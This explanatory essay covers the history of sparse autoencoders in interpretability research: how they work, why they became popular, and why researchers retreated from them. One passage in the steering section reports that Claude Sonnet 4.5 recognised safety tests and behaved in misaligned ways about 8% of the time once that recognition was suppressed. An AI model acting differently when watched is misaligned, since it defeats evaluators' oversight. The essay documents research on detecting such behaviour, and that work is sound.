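# Research fashion and herding in interpretability: the case of sparse autoencoders

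## What sparse autoencoders are and how their popularity rose and fell

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs a larger network's internal activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, and hope that each dictionary entry represents one concept a person could name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of these researchers work in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that starts from a network's activations and weights and originally aimed to reverse-engineer its computation.

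From October 2023 to March 2025, a large share of researchers in this branch of interpretability concentrated on SAEs. After SAEs lost to simpler methods in several tests, many of these researchers moved to other work, some abruptly. This raises the question, which also applies to other fields, of whether such cycles waste effort or are an efficient way to test a promising idea. The answer depends partly on whether researchers were herding, meaning that many chose SAEs because others had, beyond what their own evidence supported. It also depends on what SAEs were supposed to do and how anyone could have told whether they worked.

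### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called an activation for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small model used in early SAE research, the list has 512 numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in 512-dimensional space.

The obvious way to read an activation is one number at a time. In many layers, each number is the output of a single unit, called a neuron. Some image-recognition networks have neurons that are easy to interpret, such as those that respond to curves or to dogs' snouts. Neurons in language models are rarely so easy to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

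*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible explanation. Most of the researchers who wrote it worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is active, others that overlap with it appear slightly active too. If each concept is absent from most inputs, overlapping concepts seldom occur together, so there is little interference.

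To show that this can happen, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent most of the time, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions. A purely linear network never did this, because the effect depended on a ReLU, an output step that replaces negative numbers with zero and so filters out small amounts of interference.

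How far this carries over to real language models is less certain, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they look. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose a network with a single on-off neuron must predict the next token in four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with a different right answer. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network gets A right but must split its prediction among three answers in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two answers, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, although nothing is in superposition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups,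 leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis holds, an activation is a sum of concepts' directions, each in a certain amount. A beginner's guide, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, gives the example of a model that produces the word "prince" because its activation contains 2 units of a "royal" direction, 0.5 of "male" and 3 of "young". Nobody has the list of directions, and an SAE is an attempt to learn it from unlabeled activations alone.

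The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list c, with one number for every entry in the dictionary:

c = ReLU(Ex + b)

The decoder then uses c to build an approximation of the original activation:

x̂ = Dc + d

E and D are matrices, b and d are lists of constants, and training sets the values of all four. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching number in c is how much of that direction to add. Researchers often call a dictionary entry a latent, because "feature" already has several meanings in the field. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

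Training adjusts the SAE to make a quantity known as the loss as small as possible. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use this one:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

The squared term measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The sum in brackets is the sparsity penalty (the "L1 penalty" in most papers), and the researcher sets its weight, α. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than the activation has dimensions could copy its input without revealing anything about it. A larger α leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

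A two-dimensional example shows how the penalty works. The dictionary contains three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can rebuild the activation with zero error by using 1.2 of (1, 0) and 1.6 of (0, 1), or by using 2 of (0.6, 0.8) alone. The two-latent version has a penalty of 1.2α + 1.6α = 2.8α, while the one-latent version has a penalty of only 2α. Mixtures fall in between. For example, using 1 of (0.6, 0.8), 0.6 of (1, 0) and 0.8 of (0, 1) has a penalty of 2.4α. The penalty therefore pushes the SAE towards the single latent.

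All three directions in the example have length 1. If the SAE could stretch (0.6, 0.8) to (6, 8), the latent's value would be only 0.2, and the penalty would fall tenfold although the description was no sparser. Cunningham and colleagues hold the directions at unit length to prevent this. The penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate latent values. With α at 0.1, the loss is lowest when the single latent has a value of 1.95 rather than 2, because the drop in the penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error. This bias led researchers to other designs, including the TopK SAE, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents for each input.

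People have to work out afterwards what a latent stands for, usually from the texts on which it is active. One latent in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron in the layer behaves this way.

### Probes, steering and baselines

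A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one chosen property. To detect harmful requests, for example, they collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record the model's activation on each, and fit weights so that the weighted sum of the activation's entries is high for the harmful ones. Training a probe takes little compute, but somebody has to choose the property in advance and supply labelled examples. An SAE requires neither step, and much of its appeal lay in the prospect of finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat an SAE as a large set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. Neither tool alone proves much about mechanism, because an activation can contain information that the model never uses.

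Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. A common method is to run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, subtract one activation from the other, and add or subtract the resulting direction during later runs. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how researchers at Anthropic used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in safety tests but was good at recognising when it was being tested. When they subtracted a direction for that recognition, the model showed misaligned behaviour roughly 8% of the time. An SAE supplies ready-made directions for steering. The researcher fixes one latent at a chosen value, decodes, and adds back the original reconstruction error so that nothing else changes. In the example above, raising the single latent from 2 to 5 would move the activation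 from (1.2, 1.6) to (3, 4). Anthropic demonstrated this publicly with Golden Gate Claude, a model that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had raised one latent.

A baseline is a simpler method that a new one must beat to show its worth. The natural baseline for detecting harmful requests is a linear probe, and for steering it is often a plain instruction in the prompt. The choice of baseline can decide the result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) insist on strong baselines because, as the companion post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* explains, early results in favour of SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers looked harder for a good alternative. A baseline can also be too demanding. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting may seem an unfair baseline for steering, because developers train language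 models to follow instructions. Baselines are most informative on a downstream task, one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, because both methods are then judged by the same measure of success.

### Why an SAE is hard to grade

A linear probe can be checked against labelled examples, but an SAE has no such labels, because nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, or how many, and it is not clear that a definitive set exists. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had spent quite some time looking for a single measure of success and had found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they inspected latents by eye, counted how often each was active, measured reconstruction error, and tested the method on toy models whose features they knew.

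Reconstruction error is the easiest of these to compute, but it can mislead badly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They trained four designs of SAE on these activations, each with as many latents as there were directions. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7–9% of the known directions, nearly all of them common ones. The best, TopK, found 43%.

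A good interpretability score does not establish that a latent reflects something the model learned. Usually, a language model reads texts on which the latent is active, writes a description, and uses it to predict where the latent will be active in other texts. The score measures how accurate these predictions are. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often score about as well on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as on trained ones.

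There may also be no single right dictionary to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Similarly, in the worked example, the penalty is lower for one combined latent than for its separate parts, whichever the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates four questions that earlier studies often ran together, even though success on one does not imply success on the others. The questions are whether an SAE recovers the structure that is really there, whether the description of a latent predicts its behaviour, whether the model uses the latent in its own computation, and whether the latent helps with a practical task.

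### Chronology

The idea of describing data with a few entries from a large dictionary predates language models. Cunningham and colleagues cite 1997 work by Olshausen and Field, and Jørgensen and Hansen credit the sparse autoencoder itself to Ng and colleagues in 2011.

- **2017:** Subramanian and colleagues published SPINE, which used a sparse autoencoder to make word vectors (lists of numbers that each stand for a word) easier for people to read.
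- **September 2022:** Elhage and colleagues published their toy models of superposition.
- **Late 2022:** Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge released Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, named here with the AI safety company where they did the work. A one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the known features in their toy data. According to *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication, the technique at first struggled on real models.
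- **September 2023:** Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. The conference version of 2024 lists Robert Huben first, so some later papers cite it as Huben and colleagues.
- **4 October 2023:** Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, published their study of a one-layer language model.
- **2024:** Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI on GPT-4 and Google DeepMind on its open Gemma 2 models. The largest dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million latents. Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude in May.
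- **26 March 2025:** Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, cited their own tests on harmful requests and parallel work elsewhere. They added that SAEs would remain one of their tools.
- **December 2025:** The same team set out a wider change of direction, from reverse-engineering whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach researchers try the simplest methods first and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger goal.
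- **2026:** The dispute resumed. In February Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs with versions whose parts they had fixed at random values. In May Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025 on which SAEs had lost to simple baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues followed in October with a critical survey of 138 SAE studies.

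## How researchers came to concentrate on one method

In 2024 mechanistic interpretability was so small that a few dozen people could change its direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, estimated in April that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Anthropic's interpretability team held 17 of them and had hired ten people in 2023. One of the team's three main groups worked on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. The estimate presumably leaves out students, independent researchers and academics who worked on the subject part-time.

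### How large the concentration was

No available count of papers covers all SAE research. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, searched the academic database Scopus for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in April 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers that five large AI conferences had accepted since 2017. Neither count separates SAEs from other methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed only SAE research, but they selected their 138 studies from 199 records and warn that the yearly totals do not show how fast the literature grew.

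| Source | What it counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unboxing the Black Box* | Scopus records with the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" | 9 | 23 | – | – |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Accepted conference papers with that keyword | 13 | 27 | 100 | – |
| Lamsiyah and colleagues | SAE studies chosen for the survey | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 (to 12 October) |

All three counts probably understate the early work, much of which appeared as forum posts and web articles. Khanbayov and Kurban also left out workshops, where new topics tend to appear first. Publication dates also lag behind researchers' decisions about what to work on. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a 2024 preprint under 2025 if a conference published it that year, so part of the 2025 figure reflects projects that people chose at the height of the boom. The counts do show that mechanistic interpretability grew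 much faster than AI research as a whole. Its share of papers at the five conferences rose from about 0.1% in 2023 to 0.5% in 2025.

The best evidence of SAEs' share of interpretability research is a spreadsheet by Alice Rigg. Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles submitted to the 2025 meeting of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and listed those that looked relevant to interpretability. Of the first 97 entries, 17 name SAEs in the title, and a few more use SAEs without naming them there. Excluding nine entries that Rigg marked as not really about interpretability, the share is 19%. The true figure could be lower, because Rigg's search terms included "sparse" and "sae". ICLR (2025) received 11,603 submissions, so even at the height of the boom, SAEs were a large topic only within a very small field.

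The spreadsheet also shows an average reviewer score of about 4.9 both for the submissions that name SAEs and for the rest, which is evidence against the simple explanation that the boom happened because reviewers were easier on SAE papers. Rigg's comments suggest that topics went in and out of fashion quickly. Rigg called one entry, on how models learn from examples in the prompt, "amazing, if only we still cared". Another lost marks because "circuit analysis is so 2023", a reference to the older practice of tracing which parts of a network carry out a given behaviour.

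*Sparse Coding*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 50–100 full-time equivalents work on SAEs and related methods, but gives no derivation for this range. The entry cites Google DeepMind's negative results among the critiques, so it dates from after March 2025, when the retreat had begun. The estimate is at least as high as Anthropic's count for the whole of mechanistic interpretability a year or so earlier, although a count of full-time equivalents may include students and others whom a count of positions misses.

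Researchers' impressions suggest a stronger concentration on SAEs than Rigg's list does. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who helped create the AxBench steering benchmark, writes in his notes to a satirical song, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), that from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025, people said "mech-interp" and meant only SAEs, as if they had said "carpentry" and meant hammers. He often met junior researchers who could not conceive of another approach. Potts favours a rival family of methods, but people closer to SAEs describe the period similarly. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, called SAEs "a big focus" of recent work in the abstract of *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at the end of 2024. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, recalls great excitement in 2023 and especially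 2024.

These impressions are compatible with a share of about a fifth. Rigg's list covers anyone who submitted interpretability work to a general conference, including people who studied brain-like networks, medical data or image models. Potts described people who used the label "mech-interp", a much smaller group whose members largely read the same forums and often had the same mentors.

### Mentorship

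Many of these people entered the field through MATS, a mentorship programme that places new AI safety researchers with senior ones for some months. In summer 2023, just before the boom, it had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, reports that about a fifth of the final projects were in mechanistic interpretability and a third were on evaluations and demonstrations of what AI models can do.

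The next MATS cohort had 63 scholars, who did their main research between January and March 2024. Interpretability of some kind featured in 52% of their final presentations and took up the whole first day of the two-day symposium. By another of MATS's measures, 44% of the scholars' research was on interpretability. The previous summer's figure of a fifth covered only mechanistic interpretability. The closest winter figure is the 37% of talks on that branch, so its share had nearly doubled in half a year.

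MATS warned that backing too many mentors with the same style of research might unintentionally change the field's composition. It estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, so a single cohort of some 60 equaled 12% of the field. For summer 2024 it planned to reduce interpretability to 35% of scholars' research and to raise work on overseeing and controlling AI systems from 17% to 27%. Interpretability remained the largest track under this plan. It was also still the most popular subject among applicants and prospective mentors, so MATS was partly responding to existing demand.

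None of these percentages is for SAEs alone, but Rigg's spreadsheet gives some indication. It labels five of the 97 submissions as MATS work, and four of those concern SAEs. The fifth studies how small networks learn group operations. Five papers are too few for a reliable percentage, and Rigg may not have recognised every MATS project, but the proportion is far above the 19% for interpretability submissions in general.

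A mentor's interests could easily become a scholar's topic. In Rocket and colleagues' survey of the summer 2023 cohort, only about a quarter of scholars reported full control over their research direction. Another quarter had received a project from their mentor or picked one from a list, and the rest fell in between. This arrangement is sensible for someone with ten weeks and little experience, but it gave a few mentors a lot of influence over what scholars researched.

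Nanda, the most prominent mentor, took ten of the 63 scholars in winter 2023–24, many more than most mentors did. He chose them through an online training course with 30 participants and about 15 others who followed along without a stipend. The first three weeks were talks, reading groups and small research exercises. SAEs were among the core techniques he taught, and the reading list included Elhage and colleagues' toy models and Bricken and colleagues' SAE study. In the last two weeks the participants did research projects in pairs, and Nanda chose his scholars mainly on the results. The course therefore introduced SAEs to several times as many people as he went on to supervise. But participants also read older work on circuits and debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful at all.

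By August 2025, Nanda had, by his own count, mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. He co-authored 12 of the 43 works listed in the *Sparse Coding* entry. Those 12 include some of the most damaging findings about SAEs, such as Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison with linear probes, so the network that had spread the method later spread doubts about it too. In 2025 Nanda told applicants that SAEs were useful but that it was easy to waste effort on them when something simpler would do.

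Scholars also had a career reason to choose work that would quickly yield a paper. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% of them still named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. In the winter cohort over 60% did, making it the most common obstacle. SAE research suited these scholars because it offered many small, well-defined projects, and the leading companies were publishing instructions for doing them.

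### Announcements and open problems

Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in the dangers of advanced AI. Potts traces the link between interpretability and AI safety partly to a 2019 post there about the views of Chris Olah, who later led Anthropic's interpretability work. The post argued that people who could inspect a model's workings would be more likely to catch dangerous behaviour. Readers who accepted this had a reason beyond scientific curiosity to care about SAEs.

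The forum's index page, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, gives a rough measure of the attention each announcement received. In a saved copy of the page, Conjecture's report of December 2022 had 149 points from readers' votes. The post announcing *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, had 287, although it was ten months newer. A later copy shows that Nanda published an open-source replication with commentary on 23 October 2023, less than three weeks after the original. The replication gave others working code to start from.

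In its notes for April 2024, Anthropic also explained how to train SAEs well, listing default settings that included 200,000 training steps on batches of 2,048 or 4,096 activations. Anthropic believed its most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity* was to let the lengths of directions vary, instead of holding them at 1, and to multiply each latent's value by the length of its direction before adding it to the penalty. Stretching a direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (6, 8) while cutting the latent's value from 2 to 0.2 therefore doesn't lower the penalty, which is still based on 0.2 × 10 = 2. With the new settings, fewer than 1% of latents were "dead" (no longer responding to any input), and dictionaries could grow to several million latents without trouble.

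A recipe like this turned a loosely defined scientific question into something close to an ordinary machine learning problem, in which a researcher could change one part of the design, retrain the SAE and see whether the loss fell. Anthropic's team wrote that a consistent drop of 1% was generally enough to excite them. They also admitted that their work did not address the fact that a low loss was not their ultimate goal. By June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* had compared two competing designs, TopK and Gated SAEs, with the standard version. Of the 18 studies from 2024 in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey, half are mainly about SAE design or general methods for studying latents, while only four are mainly about text analysis, knowledge and retrieval, or safety.

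The companies also handed out unsolved problems. One in Anthropic's April notes starts from the observation that ordinary SAE training considers only which activations occur, and ignores what they do to the model's output. Olah and three colleagues proposed to penalise latents for their effects as well, by adding a term to the loss:

γ(|c₁g₁| + |c₂g₂| + |c₃g₃| + …)

Here c₁ is the value of the first latent, g₁ is the rate at which the language model's loss changes as that value rises, and γ sets the weight of the new term. The product c₁g₁ estimates how much the latent contributes to the model's loss on that input, so the term favours dictionaries in which only a few latents matter for any one prediction. A further term penalises important effects left in the reconstruction error. The team had tried the idea briefly on a one-layer model and found latents that looked about as good as usual.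 They wrote that they might not return to it for some months and that someone else might like to take it up. A newcomer who did so had an equation and a small model to test it on, and could reasonably expect people at Anthropic to read the result.

Google DeepMind's team also published a series of notes on SAE experiments that had not met its standard for a full paper. In one of them, Arthur Conmy and Nanda used an SAE on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, to break down directions that other researchers had used for steering. They reported that a single latent for anger worked better than the existing anger direction, but that the SAE's version of a direction for weddings was slightly worse than the original. Mixed results like these left plenty for other researchers to follow up.

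The method reached a much wider audience in May 2024, when Anthropic published its second large study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic then let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of that model. Users could quickly see that the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge affected the model's behaviour and that its label was roughly right. Potts credits the demonstration with inspiring much of the later research on steering, and he thinks the field became synonymous with SAEs in the period that began with its release.

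The demonstration was more limited evidence for SAEs than it looked. It showed that one latent could control one conspicuous behaviour, but not that an SAE was the best way to do this, since a plain instruction in the prompt might have done as well. It also did not show how many of the millions of other latents would have worked equally well.

Two weeks later OpenAI published its SAEs for GPT-4. *LLM Interpretability and Sparse Autoencoders*, a discussion by Arize, which makes AI monitoring software, points out a practical attraction in each company's paper: OpenAI's TopK design was simpler to tune, and Anthropic had found that trends from smaller training runs could guide larger ones. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of ready-made SAEs, at the end of July. Within about ten weeks, three of the best-known AI companies had put substantial resources into the same method.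 This was a strong signal to students choosing a topic, whether or not the companies had decided independently.

Academic events then introduced the subject to people outside the forums. In 2024 the machine learning conference ICML hosted what *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* calls the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability. It accepted papers as short as four pages and welcomed software and negative results, so it was open to far more than SAEs. In *Keynote & Tutorial*, a tutorial for neuroscientists the same year, Lindsey, Alleman and colleagues (2024) promised to cover important findings in mechanistic interpretability with a focus on SAEs. Attendees new to the field could easily have concluded that SAEs were its main method.

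### Shared tools

Researchers soon had free software for working with SAEs. SAELens is an open-source library for training SAEs and loading ones that others have trained. Neuronpedia is a website that gives each latent its own page, showing the texts on which it is most active and often a description written by a language model. Its announcement on 25 March 2024 described it as a platform for speeding up SAE research. SAE-Vis, which produces similar pages on the user's own computer, followed six days later. Gemma Scope then supplied hundreds of trained SAEs for the layers of Google's open Gemma 2 models.

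Without these tools, a researcher who wanted to know how a model represents, say, legal language first had to run the model on a very large amount of text and store the activations. The researcher then had to train several SAEs with different settings, check them for dead latents and write software to display the texts that activated each latent, all before investigating the original question. With Gemma Scope and SAELens, the researcher could load a model and a trained SAE in a few lines of code, enter some legal text and see which latents became active. Neuronpedia showed what else activated them. To test a latent's effect, the researcher could change its value and read what the model wrote.

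The effort and compute needed for other interpretability methods fell much more slowly. To trace a circuit by hand, a researcher had to devise pairs of prompts, swap activations between them one component at a time and work out an explanation that usually covered one behaviour in one model. Little of this work carried over to the next project. Linear probes took little compute to train, but each new question needed its own labelled examples. A catalogue of latents, by contrast, gave a newcomer thousands of things to look at on the first day, which could decide the choice of project for someone on a ten-week programme.

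Even with these tools, SAEs were still expensive to train. Potts estimates that the computing power needed to train Gemma Scope again would cost more than $200,000, but Google DeepMind had already paid for the original training. An SAE project was therefore almost free for an individual researcher, and that low price was little evidence of whether the field as a whole was spending its money well.

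Shared tools also made results easier to compare, and so easier to publish. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) offered a common set of tests and a large collection of SAEs to run them on, so anyone with a new design could report how it scored against existing ones. Its 15 authors include Joseph Bloom, who created SAELens, Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, and Nanda. Much of the field's tools, training and evaluation standards thus came from one small circle of collaborators.

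Mechanistic interpretability had nearly doubled its share at MATS by March 2024, when Neuronpedia was only just opening and Gemma Scope was still months away, so the tools can explain little of that early rise. Anthropic's first study and the interests of a few mentors are more likely causes. The tools mattered more from the summer of 2024, when Golden Gate Claude had brought in more people and an SAE project was often the easiest one for them to start.

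## Three views of the boom and the retreat

Researchers who took part in the boom, or watched it closely, disagree about whether it was a mistake. Some think the field settled on SAEs before it had good reason to. Others think a method with so much potential deserved heavy investment, even though it later disappointed. A third view is that the mistake came in 2025, when many people gave up a useful method because it had not done everything they hoped. These views concern different moments, so a person can hold more than one, and several people do.

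### The field converged too early

Potts made this criticism while the boom was still growing. On 5 August 2024, days after Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, he tweeted that "the rapid convergence around SAEs seems premature to me". He added that SAEs had no record of empirical successes to justify focusing on them exclusively.

In his 2026 notes, Potts asks what else could have justified the investment in SAEs. He associates SAE research with LessWrong and its Bayesian view of belief, in which a person starts with some degree of confidence in an idea, called a prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. A strong prior can rest on theory alone, so Potts grants that deep investment might have made sense before there were many experiments if the mathematical case for SAEs had been airtight. He thinks the case was shaky, for two reasons.

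One problem is faithfulness. Sparser descriptions look easier to interpret but leave out more of the activation, so researchers tend to be most drawn to the SAEs they should trust least.

The other is uniqueness. Two SAEs can rebuild activations perfectly and be equally sparse, yet learn different concepts. Suppose a model represents bridges with a single direction, which has strength 2 whenever a text mentions a bridge. One SAE might have a single latent for that direction. Another might have two latents with the same direction, one active on travel writing and the other on engineering reports. On either kind of text, both SAEs rebuild the bridge part of the activation exactly with one latent and incur the same penalty of 2α, so the loss doesn't favour either SAE.

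Potts also doubts the main attraction of SAEs, that they can find concepts nobody had thought to look for. An SAE's dictionary has a fixed size, while the number of possible concepts is probably infinite, and nobody has shown that training reliably picks out the most general or most common ones. When a concept is missing from the dictionary, the researcher cannot tell whether the model lacks it or the SAE failed to capture it. The only way to find out with SAEs is to change the settings and train again, which is expensive. Potts thinks that by many measures it is cheaper to train thousands or even millions of tiny supervised models than one large SAE. He adds that the discovery is less open-ended than advertised, because researchers who do not see the latents they expect adjust the setup until they do.

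Potts concludes that, with neither strong theory nor strong results, it would have been rational for the field to spread its effort over several methods. He blames the convergence partly on a reluctance to use shared benchmarks. Olah and his colleague Adam Jermyn had argued that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore without fixed measures of success. Potts has some sympathy with this view. He began his career in linguistics, which still works that way, and he jokes that Noam Chomsky's "Minimalist Program" is still a program after 30 years.

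But he thinks such freedom mostly helps people who are already well known. If an outsider's idea does well on a benchmark, others are likely to look at it. Without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, and everyone else must keep justifying their assumptions. Potts accepts that benchmarks can also lead people to refine old ideas, but he replies that his group built AxBench in a few months on a tiny budget, so Anthropic could easily afford a new one every week. He admits to some sour grapes about Anthropic's influence.

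Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher and longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability, is harsher. When Google DeepMind's team announced its wider change of direction in December 2025, he replied that the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture" and named Olah as the person it admired. He called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and pointed out that he had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety.

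His reasons appear in Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for the website AI Frontiers. The first is about complexity. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that explaining an AI model by starting from its smallest parts is as unpromising as forecasting the weather by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They suggest that if so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a much simpler model instead. The details it leaves out are mostly unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

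The second reason is the record of earlier methods, several of which caused excitement and then faltered:

- Feature visualisations, introduced in 2015, are images meant to show what a neuron in an image classifier responds to. They often looked abstract and strange unless researchers hand-picked them.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision. In a 2020 test, they barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
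- In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in BERT, a language model, seemed to have a clear meaning on one set of sentences and a quite different one on another.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that performed one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Someone who knew this history in late 2023 would have expected SAEs to disappoint as well. Hendrycks and Hiscott want attention to mechanistic interpretability to depend on such results, rather than mainly on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. They suspect that the approach appeals to mathematically inclined people who would like AI models to be tidier than they are.

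Potts and Hendrycks agree that the field rushed, but they disagree about what researchers should have worked on instead. Potts wanted more variety within interpretability, including the causal methods that his own group develops. Hendrycks wanted less mechanistic interpretability and more representation engineering, an approach he helped develop that studies patterns of activity across many neurons at once. *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum discussion of his article, opens by asking why SAEs and representation engineering cannot both be useful. Hendrycks's argument from size is also stronger against explaining a whole model than against listing the main concepts active on one input, and such a list would have been enough for many users of SAEs.

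### It was a reasonable bet

The people who invested most in SAEs defend the decision by pointing to what the method might have achieved. In July 2025 Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had once seen SAEs as a possible game changer, and so "worth a lot of effort in case they would be". Smith and colleagues on his team had argued similarly in March, writing that the research community's large investment was most justified by the hope that SAEs would transform everything else people wanted to do with interpretability.

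That hope was reasonable because a successful SAE could help with many problems. If its dictionary could turn any activation into a short, accurate list of concepts, researchers could start from that list when checking a model for deception, debugging a strange answer, or tracing how the model reached a conclusion. A moderate chance of getting such a tool could be worth more than a method certain to solve only one of these problems.

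SAEs also gave researchers a way to try to find interpretable directions. Nobody could define "interpretable" mathematically, so nobody could train a network to look for it directly. Sparsity is easy to define and therefore to optimise. Nanda says that researchers used sparsity as a proxy for what they actually cared about, and calls this "a very important and weird logical leap".

The early results gave some reason to think the proxy worked. Nanda's example comes from Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model. The researchers found a latent that responded to Base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits, and when they looked harder they found three. One picked out digits, apparently because of how the model splits such strings into tokens. Another responded to strings that encoded ordinary text instead of random data. Nanda says he would not have expected any of this,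 even though the model was extremely simple. The researchers who bet on SAEs therefore had more than theory to go on, and it was sensible to try the method on a large model.

Argument alone could not have shown how well the method would work. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell an SAE's fundamental flaws from its fixable ones, and feature absorption illustrates why. Suppose a model represents both "this word starts with E" and "this word is *elephant*". On the word "elephant", the SAE's latents for both should be active. But because "elephant" always starts with E, the SAE can store the first-letter fact in the elephant latent and leave the other latent off, which is sparser. The other latent then stands for "starts with E but is not *elephant*". As the same thing happens with other words, that latent gains more exceptions and stops matching any concept a person would use.

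Anyone who saw this in 2024 could fairly have concluded that sparsity was the wrong goal. Some of Nanda's MATS scholars then helped to develop Matryoshka SAEs, a design with extra constraints that make the SAE less sparse than it would otherwise be. Smith and colleagues describe this as a fairly small change to the loss that seems to have made substantial progress on absorption. Researchers who had dropped SAEs at the first serious flaw would not have discovered that this flaw could be at least partly fixed.

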